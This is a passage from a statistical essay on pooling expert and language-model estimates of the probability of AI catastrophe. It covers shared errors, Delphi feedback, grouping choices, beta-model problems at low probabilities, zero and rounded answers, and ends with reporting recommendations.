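Some assumptions are shared by only some of the groups. If two of three groups share an error with variance U, the error adds 4U/9 to the variance of the pooled value, twice as much as two independent errors with the same variance would add. An analyst could easily mistake the agreement between those two groups for confirmation.

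The wording of the question affects every respondent. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5% was conditional on no new safeguards, and Kestin and Soares asked their audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents aren't wrong to accept such a premise, but it is a mistake to quote the result as the unconditional chance of catastrophe.

Experts also read the same things. Before a probabilistic Delphi study starts, its organisers give all the experts a dossier of evidence. Wilson and colleagues say this makes it hard to assume that the experts judge independently. If the dossier omits an important study, every group will probably overlook it. AI researchers who answer a one-shot survey get no dossier, but presumably many of them know the same papers and essays.

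Prominent people may have a similar effect. At the Harvard event, Soares, who co-wrote the book under discussion, spoke for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with a moderator who raised objections, and then took questions. The median answer rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

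Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and this doesn't show whom AI researchers defer to. But it suggests that one person can move many newcomers in the same direction in about an hour. If those newcomers later gave different reasons in a survey, an analyst might put them in different groups and miss the common source. In the adversarial collaboration, even people who knew the subject well said they would cut their estimates sharply if a few named safety researchers cut theirs.

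People who never entered the field, or who ignored the survey, are missing from every group, and it isn't clear whether their absence raises or lowers the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the field attracts believers in AI, but Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice could instead bias researchers towards low estimates of the danger, perhaps because people who are very worried about a technology don't want to build it. An analyst who knew the direction of the bias could correct the estimate, but one who doesn't can only widen the interval by choosing a larger B.

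### Does Delphi feedback make it worse?

Circulating everyone's reasons could correct a mistake or spread it. Rowe and Wright report that panellists' answers generally converge over the rounds, and this can make the model's interval too narrow even if nobody learns anything. Suppose that B is 0 in the example above and feedback moves each group halfway towards the overall average. The pooled estimate is still 5% and no more accurate. But the groups are now closer together, which reduces T from 2.25 to 0.56 and shrinks the calculated interval from 1–22% to 2–11%. Feedback has turned part of the groups' separate errors into a shared error, which an analyst can detect only by checking the first-round answers.

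So it matters whether people move towards better reasons or towards the majority. Rowe and Wright's own experiment supported circulating reasons. But their review also covers studies in which feedback, usually just averages, did not help or left panels less accurate than people who answered again without feedback.

A larger experiment was less encouraging about reasons. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), 252 people recruited online made ten short-term yes-or-no forecasts. Each participant then saw 6 to 18 other answers with rationales, always with a two-to-one majority against their own. Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten, about as often for the worse as for the better. Accuracy improved no more when each side had three different rationales than when it had one.

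So the participants mostly ignored both the majority and the reasons. But they weren't experts, and most of them started with the right answer on eight of the ten questions, so the majority they saw was often wrong.

Groups do better when someone can show that an answer is correct. *DeliData* (2021) is a collection of discussions in which small groups solved problems. In 35% of the discussions where only one participant had been right beforehand, that person convinced at least one other. Groups talked someone out of a correct answer in only 4% of all discussions. But no panellist can show the others that an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is correct.

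*Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011) recommends collecting detailed reasoning from panellists and using it as feedback, as the best available clue to where the truth lies. That is good advice if somebody on the panel has a better argument than the rest, but it won't correct an assumption that nobody on the panel questions. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament barely changed their AI estimates in four months of discussion, so conformity doesn't seem to have been a big problem there.

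### Panels of language models

A panel of language models is an extreme case, because its members can have nearly all their knowledge in common. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran Delphi studies in which language models played five different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. A model also acted as the mediator, summarising the estimates and arguments between rounds.

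The panels' estimates were good where Lorenz and Fritz could check them. Panels running on two leading models had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points when predicting how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. But the personas provided much less variety than their descriptions suggest. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a human expert study on how much AI would help ransomware gangs and measured how far the estimates differed.

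| Comparison | Average difference in the first round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The five personas, specialists from different fields, agreed to within half a point, but changing the underlying model would move the estimate several times as far. An analyst who treated the personas as groups might conclude from their agreement that the estimate was very reliable. The difference between models persisted partly because each panel ran on a single model, so panellists on different models never saw each other's answers.

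Coding the rationales would not have helped much either. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model label the human and AI rationales for 11 patterns of reasoning, such as anchoring on a baseline. The patterns explained only about 2% of the variance beyond what the panel and the task explained. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models, not by the final spread.

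Different base models can still make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 questions with known outcomes in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure overstates how much their mistakes overlap, because every forecast is scored against the same yes-or-no outcome. For example, two forecasters who correctly give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads have identical errors however it lands.

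The direction of the errors is better evidence, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed this. They are old, but better models may not solve the problem. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 language models in which errors were most correlated among the larger and more accurate ones.

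Whether sharing rationales helps seems to depend on how different the panellists are. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. They measured accuracy by log loss, the log-score with its sign reversed.

| Group | Change in log loss after sharing | p-value |
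|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, different information | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Lower is better, so sharing made the mixed groups about 4% more accurate but didn't improve the copies' accuracy. This is modest evidence, since only one of four comparisons was significant and Schneider and Schramm didn't adjust for making several comparisons. The background information they supplied didn't improve the forecasts, so the experiment can't show whether pooling facts improves models' forecasts.

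Panels of copies can also conform. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes panels of three identical AI judges, in which researchers steered some judges towards the right answer and others towards a wrong one. After a debate, the judges steered towards the right answer were correct 97.1% of the time and the misled judges 3.9% of the time. Once the panel deliberated, these rates moved to 84.7% and 15.3%. The majority view tended to win, whether or not it was correct.

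Human experts differ from one another far more than copies of a model do. But if many experts start consulting the same few models before answering surveys, they could come to share the models' errors. Spiro looked for such an effect among forecasters on a prediction website after ChatGPT appeared and found none, though the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

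### What could inform B

Related forecasts with known outcomes are probably the best source of evidence. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI progress, but both underestimated it. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes a hierarchical model that includes a bias for each group of experts. The model assumes that a group's bias is the same on every question, and all the questions in its data had resolved. Climate scientists can also use past outcomes. *Exploiting strength, discounting weakness* (2013) combines climate simulators, all of them imperfect, with historical observations and prior knowledge.

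Because there is no record of AI catastrophes, an analyst would have to estimate the common error from other questions. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) shows how this can succeed or fail in simulated opinion surveys. Zerhoudi had six language models answer 60 questions as if they were people from 12 countries, then compared the results with real survey answers. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Zerhoudi estimated the common error on each question from seven of the countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while the disagreement between the models did not change.

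When Zerhoudi instead applied corrections from unrelated questions, the error typically rose to 24.6 points. This should worry a decision maker who wants to correct extinction estimates using forecasts of benchmark scores, because the two may have little in common. She could still treat the benchmark forecasts as a sign that experts can all be wrong together, and choose a B above zero without assuming which way they err.

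She can also rely more on differences between estimates than on the estimates themselves. About 65% of the models' common error in Zerhoudi's study was the same in every country, so that part cancelled out when one country was compared with another. In the Delphi study, the estimated probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% when pragmatic safeguards were assumed, which roughly halved the odds. That reduction could be about right even if both estimates are far too high or too low, provided that the experts' common mistakes affect both equally.

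Rewording a question can expose the part of a shared error that comes from the wording. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the size of the payment, but four of the five panellists on each AI panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Their agreement did not reveal the problem. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that the AI estimates differed from the human experts' answers, found the cause in the rationales and stated the question more clearly. One panel's estimates then came within 6% of the human median in every scenario.

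Organisers of AI surveys could give random subsets of respondents different wordings of a question and measure how much the pooled estimate changes. The two main extinction questions in the 2023 researcher survey had medians of 5% and 10%, which are 0.75 apart in log-odds. If we treat these medians as two draws from the possible wordings, their variance is about 0.3. This figure is very rough and leaves out every error that doesn't change with the wording, so B should probably be larger.

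Recruiting experts from outside the shared literature can also help. Rowe and Wright recommend panellists whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem over specialists from a single field. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five AI forecasts on 113 questions and found evidence that an unusual forecaster is valuable. Removing Grok 4, only the third most accurate model by itself, lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their predictions were so similar to each other.

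For a survey on AI catastrophe, the outsiders might be engineers who study nuclear accidents or historians of arms control. If they learned how current AI systems work without reading the usual arguments about AI risk, and still gave estimates close to those of AI researchers, the decision maker would have some reason to lower B. If their estimates were very different, she would have to judge whether the outsiders or the AI researchers had missed something.

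## How much the choice of groups changes the pooled figure

An error that all the experts share stays the same however the analyst groups them, but the pooled estimate can change a lot. Suppose 100 experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Sixty say 2% because they expect safety techniques to keep up with AI. Thirty say 10% because they worry that criminals or governments will misuse it. Ten say 50% because they expect AI systems to escape human control. These numbers are invented, but real answers are also mostly low with a few very high ones.

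### One panel, every method

| Method | Weight on the 2%, 10% and 50% groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Only the middle answers count | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 60, 30 and 10 | 4.8% |
| Arithmetic mean | 60, 30 and 10 | 9.2% |
| Equal weight per group, averaging log-odds | A third each | 11.6% |
| Equal weight per group, averaging probabilities | A third each | 20.7% |

The highest result is ten times the lowest. Giving each group the same weight more than doubles the result on either scale, and switching from log-odds to ordinary probabilities nearly doubles it again. Because everyone in a group gives the same answer here, a hierarchical model would weight the three groups equally.

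An analyst who wants to discount shared reasoning could count each group as one expert and add up the evidence, as in Kahn's model. If the groups reason independently, the result depends almost entirely on the probability everyone started from. It is 16% for a starting probability of 10%, 45% for 5%, and 84% for 2%. An analyst who keeps the groups apart would report their estimates of 2%, 10% and 50%.

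### Regrouping the same answers

Suppose a second analyst reads the reasons given by the ten people who said 50%. Five expect AI systems to deceive their developers, and the other five expect people to hand over control gradually. She could reasonably count these as one reason or two. She might also merge the first two groups if she thinks both believe people will stay in control of AI.

| Grouping | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities |
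|---|---|---|
| Original three groups | 11.6% | 20.7% |
| 50% group split in two | 17.9% | 28.0% |
| 2% group split in two | 7.6% | 16.0% |
| 2% and 10% groups merged | 15.9% | 27.3% |
| 10% and 50% groups merged | 5.9% | 11.0% |

The pooled figure changes with the grouping even though nobody on the panel has changed an answer. Splitting the 50% group or merging the 2% and 10% groups raises the figure, because either change gives the ten people who said 50% half of the total weight instead of a third. Merging the 10% and 50% groups lowers it, because the 60 people who said 2% then have half of the weight.

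Differences of this size could easily change a headline result. Saeri and colleagues reported that 18 of their 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe without new safeguards. They call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to their definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. A change in grouping could do the same. The invented panel's ordinary mean is just below 10%, but when the analyst averages probabilities with equal weight per group, the result is above 10% under all five groupings.

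### Who gains from splitting a group

This gives an analyst who thinks AI is dangerous a reason to see fine distinctions among the pessimists and none among the optimists. An analyst with the opposite view could split the 2% group into three and get a pooled figure of 5.9% on the log-odds scale. Neither analyst has to be dishonest, since people naturally notice more variety in arguments they take seriously. Hiding the estimates from the coders helps, but they can usually tell from a rationale about extinction which side its author is on.

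Respondents who knew about the method could exploit it. The ten people at 50% could agree to write about two different dangers and raise the pooled figure from 11.6% to 17.9%. If they persuaded the analyst that they had ten different reasons, the figure would reach 38%. Doubling the ordinary mean would require them to recruit about 30 more people who also say 50%. So the organisers should settle their grouping rules before the survey but not show them to respondents until it closes.

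Defenders of grouping can reply that a headcount is open to manipulation too, because a group can dominate it by recruiting more members. Wilson and colleagues want to prevent this, and I think they are right that a group's size doesn't entitle it to more influence when the aim is to estimate the probability of the event. But recruiting takes work and visibly increases the number of respondents, whereas a coder can split a group with one decision that readers can't see unless the analyst publishes the alternative groupings.

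A more technical reply is that two halves of a split group shouldn't count as two independent groups. If their deviations from the overall value have correlation c, the pair should count as 2/(1 + c) groups. On the log-odds scale, the split panel gives 17.9% when c is 0 and 13.9% when c is 0.5, and it goes back to 11.6% when c is 1. The correction is sensible because the result changes gradually as two reasons become more alike. But the analyst has to choose c, and she can't learn much about it from a panel with three or four groups.

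### From ten experts to two thousand

The pump example had ten experts, while the largest AI surveys have thousands. The same model does quite different things at the two sizes.

Real groups have some spread, so suppose that answers vary within the three groups but that the groups' average log-odds still correspond to 2%, 10% and 50%. With the group shares fixed at 60%, 30% and 10%, the group-weight formula gives these results on the log-odds scale for two ratios of the variance within groups to the variance between them:

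| Panel | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| 100 experts | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 2,000 experts | 11.6% | 11.3% |

With ten experts, the result lies between the headcount figure of 4.8% and the equal-weight figure of 11.6%, and where it falls depends heavily on the ratio. With 2,000 experts, the groups get nearly equal weights even if they are quite loose.

Partial pooling also moves the estimates for individual groups more on the panel of ten than in the survey of 2,000. At a ratio of 1, the single expert on the panel who says 50% is weak evidence about her group, so the model moves the group's value about halfway to the overall one, to 23%. In the survey, 200 people share her view, and their group's value moves only to 49.7%. When each group has hundreds of people, partial pooling mainly reweights the groups.

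The number of groups therefore matters much more than the number of respondents. Three groups at 2%, 10% and 50% give a rough 95% interval for the overall value of 1% to 54%, even if we treat the observed spread between groups as exact. Every regrouped log-odds result in the table lies inside this interval, which is somewhat reassuring. But splitting the 50% group in two raises the pooled estimate and changes the interval to 3–58%, which is about a sixth narrower on the log-odds scale, without any new evidence.

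### The beta model at low probabilities

The results so far come from simple weighted averages. Wilson and colleagues propose an event model that uses beta distributions, which behave strangely at the low probabilities many AI researchers give.

If a group has value p and prior sample size n, the density of an individual answer x is proportional to

x^(np − 1) × (1 − x)^(n(1 − p) − 1)

When np is less than 1, the first exponent is negative and the density rises without limit as x approaches zero. Wilson and colleagues used prior sample sizes of about 10, so this happens for any group value below 10%. At a group value of 2%, half of the group's members would answer below about 0.2% under the model. n would have to be above 50 to give a peak around 2% instead of a spike at zero, and above 1,000 to give one around 0.1%. None of the answers in the pump example was below 9%, so the problem hardly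 arose there.

The spike gives very small answers a lot of influence. Suppose the decision maker is comparing group values of 2% and 5%, with n at 10. If one expert lowers her answer from one in ten thousand to one in a million, the evidence for 2% over 5% becomes four times stronger. Probably few people can tell those two probabilities apart.

The model can also overestimate when everyone agrees, for example when every group's value is exactly 2%, the prior sample size between groups is fixed at 10, and the decision maker starts with a uniform prior.

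| Groups, all at 2% | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| Unlimited | 5.6% |

One cause is the uniform prior, which has a mean of 50% and gives only a 2% chance to values below 2%, so with few groups it pulls low estimates up. More groups weaken that pull, but the result still doesn't fall to 2%. Under the model, if the true overall value were 2%, most groups would probably be far below it, so several groups at exactly 2% are evidence that the overall value is higher. In the full model, enough agreement between groups would correct this, but three groups are too few with the pump example's hyperparameters.

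For the invented panel, with group values of 2%, 10% and 50% and the same fixed sample size, the beta model gives about 16% under a uniform prior. Under a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5%, it gives about 11%.

Raising the prior sample sizes would remove the spike, but Wilson and colleagues show that raising either one also quickly increases the correlation the decision maker expects between experts in different groups. A model with normal distributions on the log-odds scale is a better fix because it has a single hump at any probability, and with a vague prior, three groups at 2% give a pooled figure of 2%.

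An informative prior also helps if it comes from a source other than the experts being pooled. Using a prior from an earlier AI survey would often count the same arguments, and sometimes the same people, twice.

### Answers of exactly zero

An answer of 0% is a problem for both models. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity. *Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression* (2025) explains that in a beta model, the likelihood of an answer of 0% or 100% is either zero or infinite. With n at 10, one expert who says 0% makes every group value above 10% impossible and every value below 10% infinitely likely. One who says 100% makes every value below 90% impossible and every value above 90% infinitely likely.

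Answers at or near 0% are common. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' question about future AI advances with 241 language models. The researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, so at least one in twenty researchers gave an answer that was 0% or rounds to it. Kauk fitted beta models only to the language models' answers, which included no exact 0 or 1 after averaging over repeated runs. The researchers' answers would have needed adjusting first, because a standard beta model can't be fitted to exact 0s or 1s.

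Some skilled forecasters also give estimates of zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament on existential risk, found that 3% to 6% of the forecasts on each of four extinction questions were zeros, and that superforecasters gave at least two-thirds of them. The analysis left the zeros out of its pooled figures, which is convenient but removes the most optimistic forecasts.

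Suppose six of the 60 people in the invented panel's first group had said 0% instead of 2%.

| Treatment of the six zeros | Geometric mean of odds | Equal weight per group, averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| Replace them with 0.1% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Replace them with one in a million | 2.7% | 8.6% |

The arithmetic mean would be 9.7% without the six people and 9.1% with their zeros taken literally. Another common fix shifts every answer slightly towards the middle by an amount that depends on the sample size. It turns a zero into 0.5% on a panel of 100 but into 0.04% in a survey of 1,321, even though the expert's opinion doesn't depend on how many other people took part.

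Statisticians have built models for data that include answers of exactly 0% or 100%. A zero-inflated model estimates the chance that someone answers 0% and models the other answers separately. This makes sense if people who say 0% think differently from everyone else, for instance because they consider extinction impossible. Kubinec (2022) proposes ordered beta regression, which uses one underlying scale with two cut points. People below the lower cut point answer 0%, those above the upper one answer 100%, and those in between give intermediate numbers. This model suits a survey in which 0% usually means "too small to bother with". Both models still use a beta distribution for the intermediate answers, so the spike near zero can remain.

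A third possibility is that the respondent misread the question. When Grace and colleagues asked a different question, about what drives AI progress, they got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that respondents had misunderstood it. No model can correct for that unless researchers know which answers were mistakes, but survey designers could ask anyone who enters 0% whether they mean impossible or just very unlikely.

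Survey designers can avoid zeros by offering ranges, but ranges hide differences between small probabilities. Kestin and Soares gave their Harvard audience seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", and coded each answer as the midpoint of its range. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and someone who believes it is 4% both count as 2.5%. This has little effect on an arithmetic mean but a serious one on a log-odds average, because in log-odds those two people are further apart than people who say 4% and 99%.

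### Rounded answers

Even the answers between the endpoints are less exact than they look. Manski and Molinari found strong evidence in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) that people round the probabilities they report, although researchers usually take these answers at face value. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari extended the work in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018), using the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of older people. Of the responses about the chance of an economic depression within ten years, 23% were exactly 50%, 15% were 0% or 100%, and only about 1% were not multiples of five.

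About half the respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about one in twenty did the opposite. This is mildly encouraging for extinction surveys, where most answers are low.

Giustinelli and colleagues use a person's other answers to infer how coarsely she rounds, then replace each answer with a range. For example, someone who answers 5% and 85% to some questions and 30% and 60% to others appears to round to the nearest 5 points near the ends and to the nearest 10 in the middle. They would then replace her 5% with a range of 2.5% to 7.5%, and her 30% with 25% to 35%. The method works well on the survey they used because respondents gave an average of 107 answers each over the years. A one-shot AI survey collects far too few answers per person, but researchers could try the method on a monthly panel such as LEAP.

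Suppose that in the invented panel, an answer of 2% could mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, 10% could mean 5% to 15%, and 50% could mean 25% to 75%. Giving each group equal weight and averaging log-odds would then produce 6% if everyone's real opinion were at the bottom of their range, and 19% if everyone's were at the top. These are extreme cases, since people are unlikely to all round in the same direction. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) reviews methods that an analyst can use to narrow the range when the survey has enough information. Some of these methods model the underlying value and the way people report it together.

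The 50% answers deserve particular suspicion. Giustinelli and colleagues cite earlier researchers who proposed that some people say 50% to signal that they don't know. In the invented panel, ten people at 50% get a third of the weight under equal weighting. If half of them mean "no idea", the analyst is treating non-answers as estimates and making 50% one of the most influential answers in the survey. Their rationales should show who has an argument for 50%, so they are worth reading even if the analyst pools without groups.

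### What to report

Nobody can remove all of these choices, but an analyst can show what they do. A report of a grouped estimate should include:

- the size of each group, its average and spread, and an example of the reasoning that puts someone in it
- the ordinary mean and median of all the answers, so that readers can see how far the grouping moved the result
- the result under at least one finer and one coarser grouping, with a note of which grouping the analyst chose before seeing the estimates
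- averages of both log-odds and ordinary probabilities
- results under at least two priors, including one centred on a low probability, along with all the hyperparameters
- the number of answers at 0%, 50% and 100%, how the analyst treated them, and the result under another reasonable treatment
- the anonymised answers with their group labels, so that someone who disagrees with the grouping can try another
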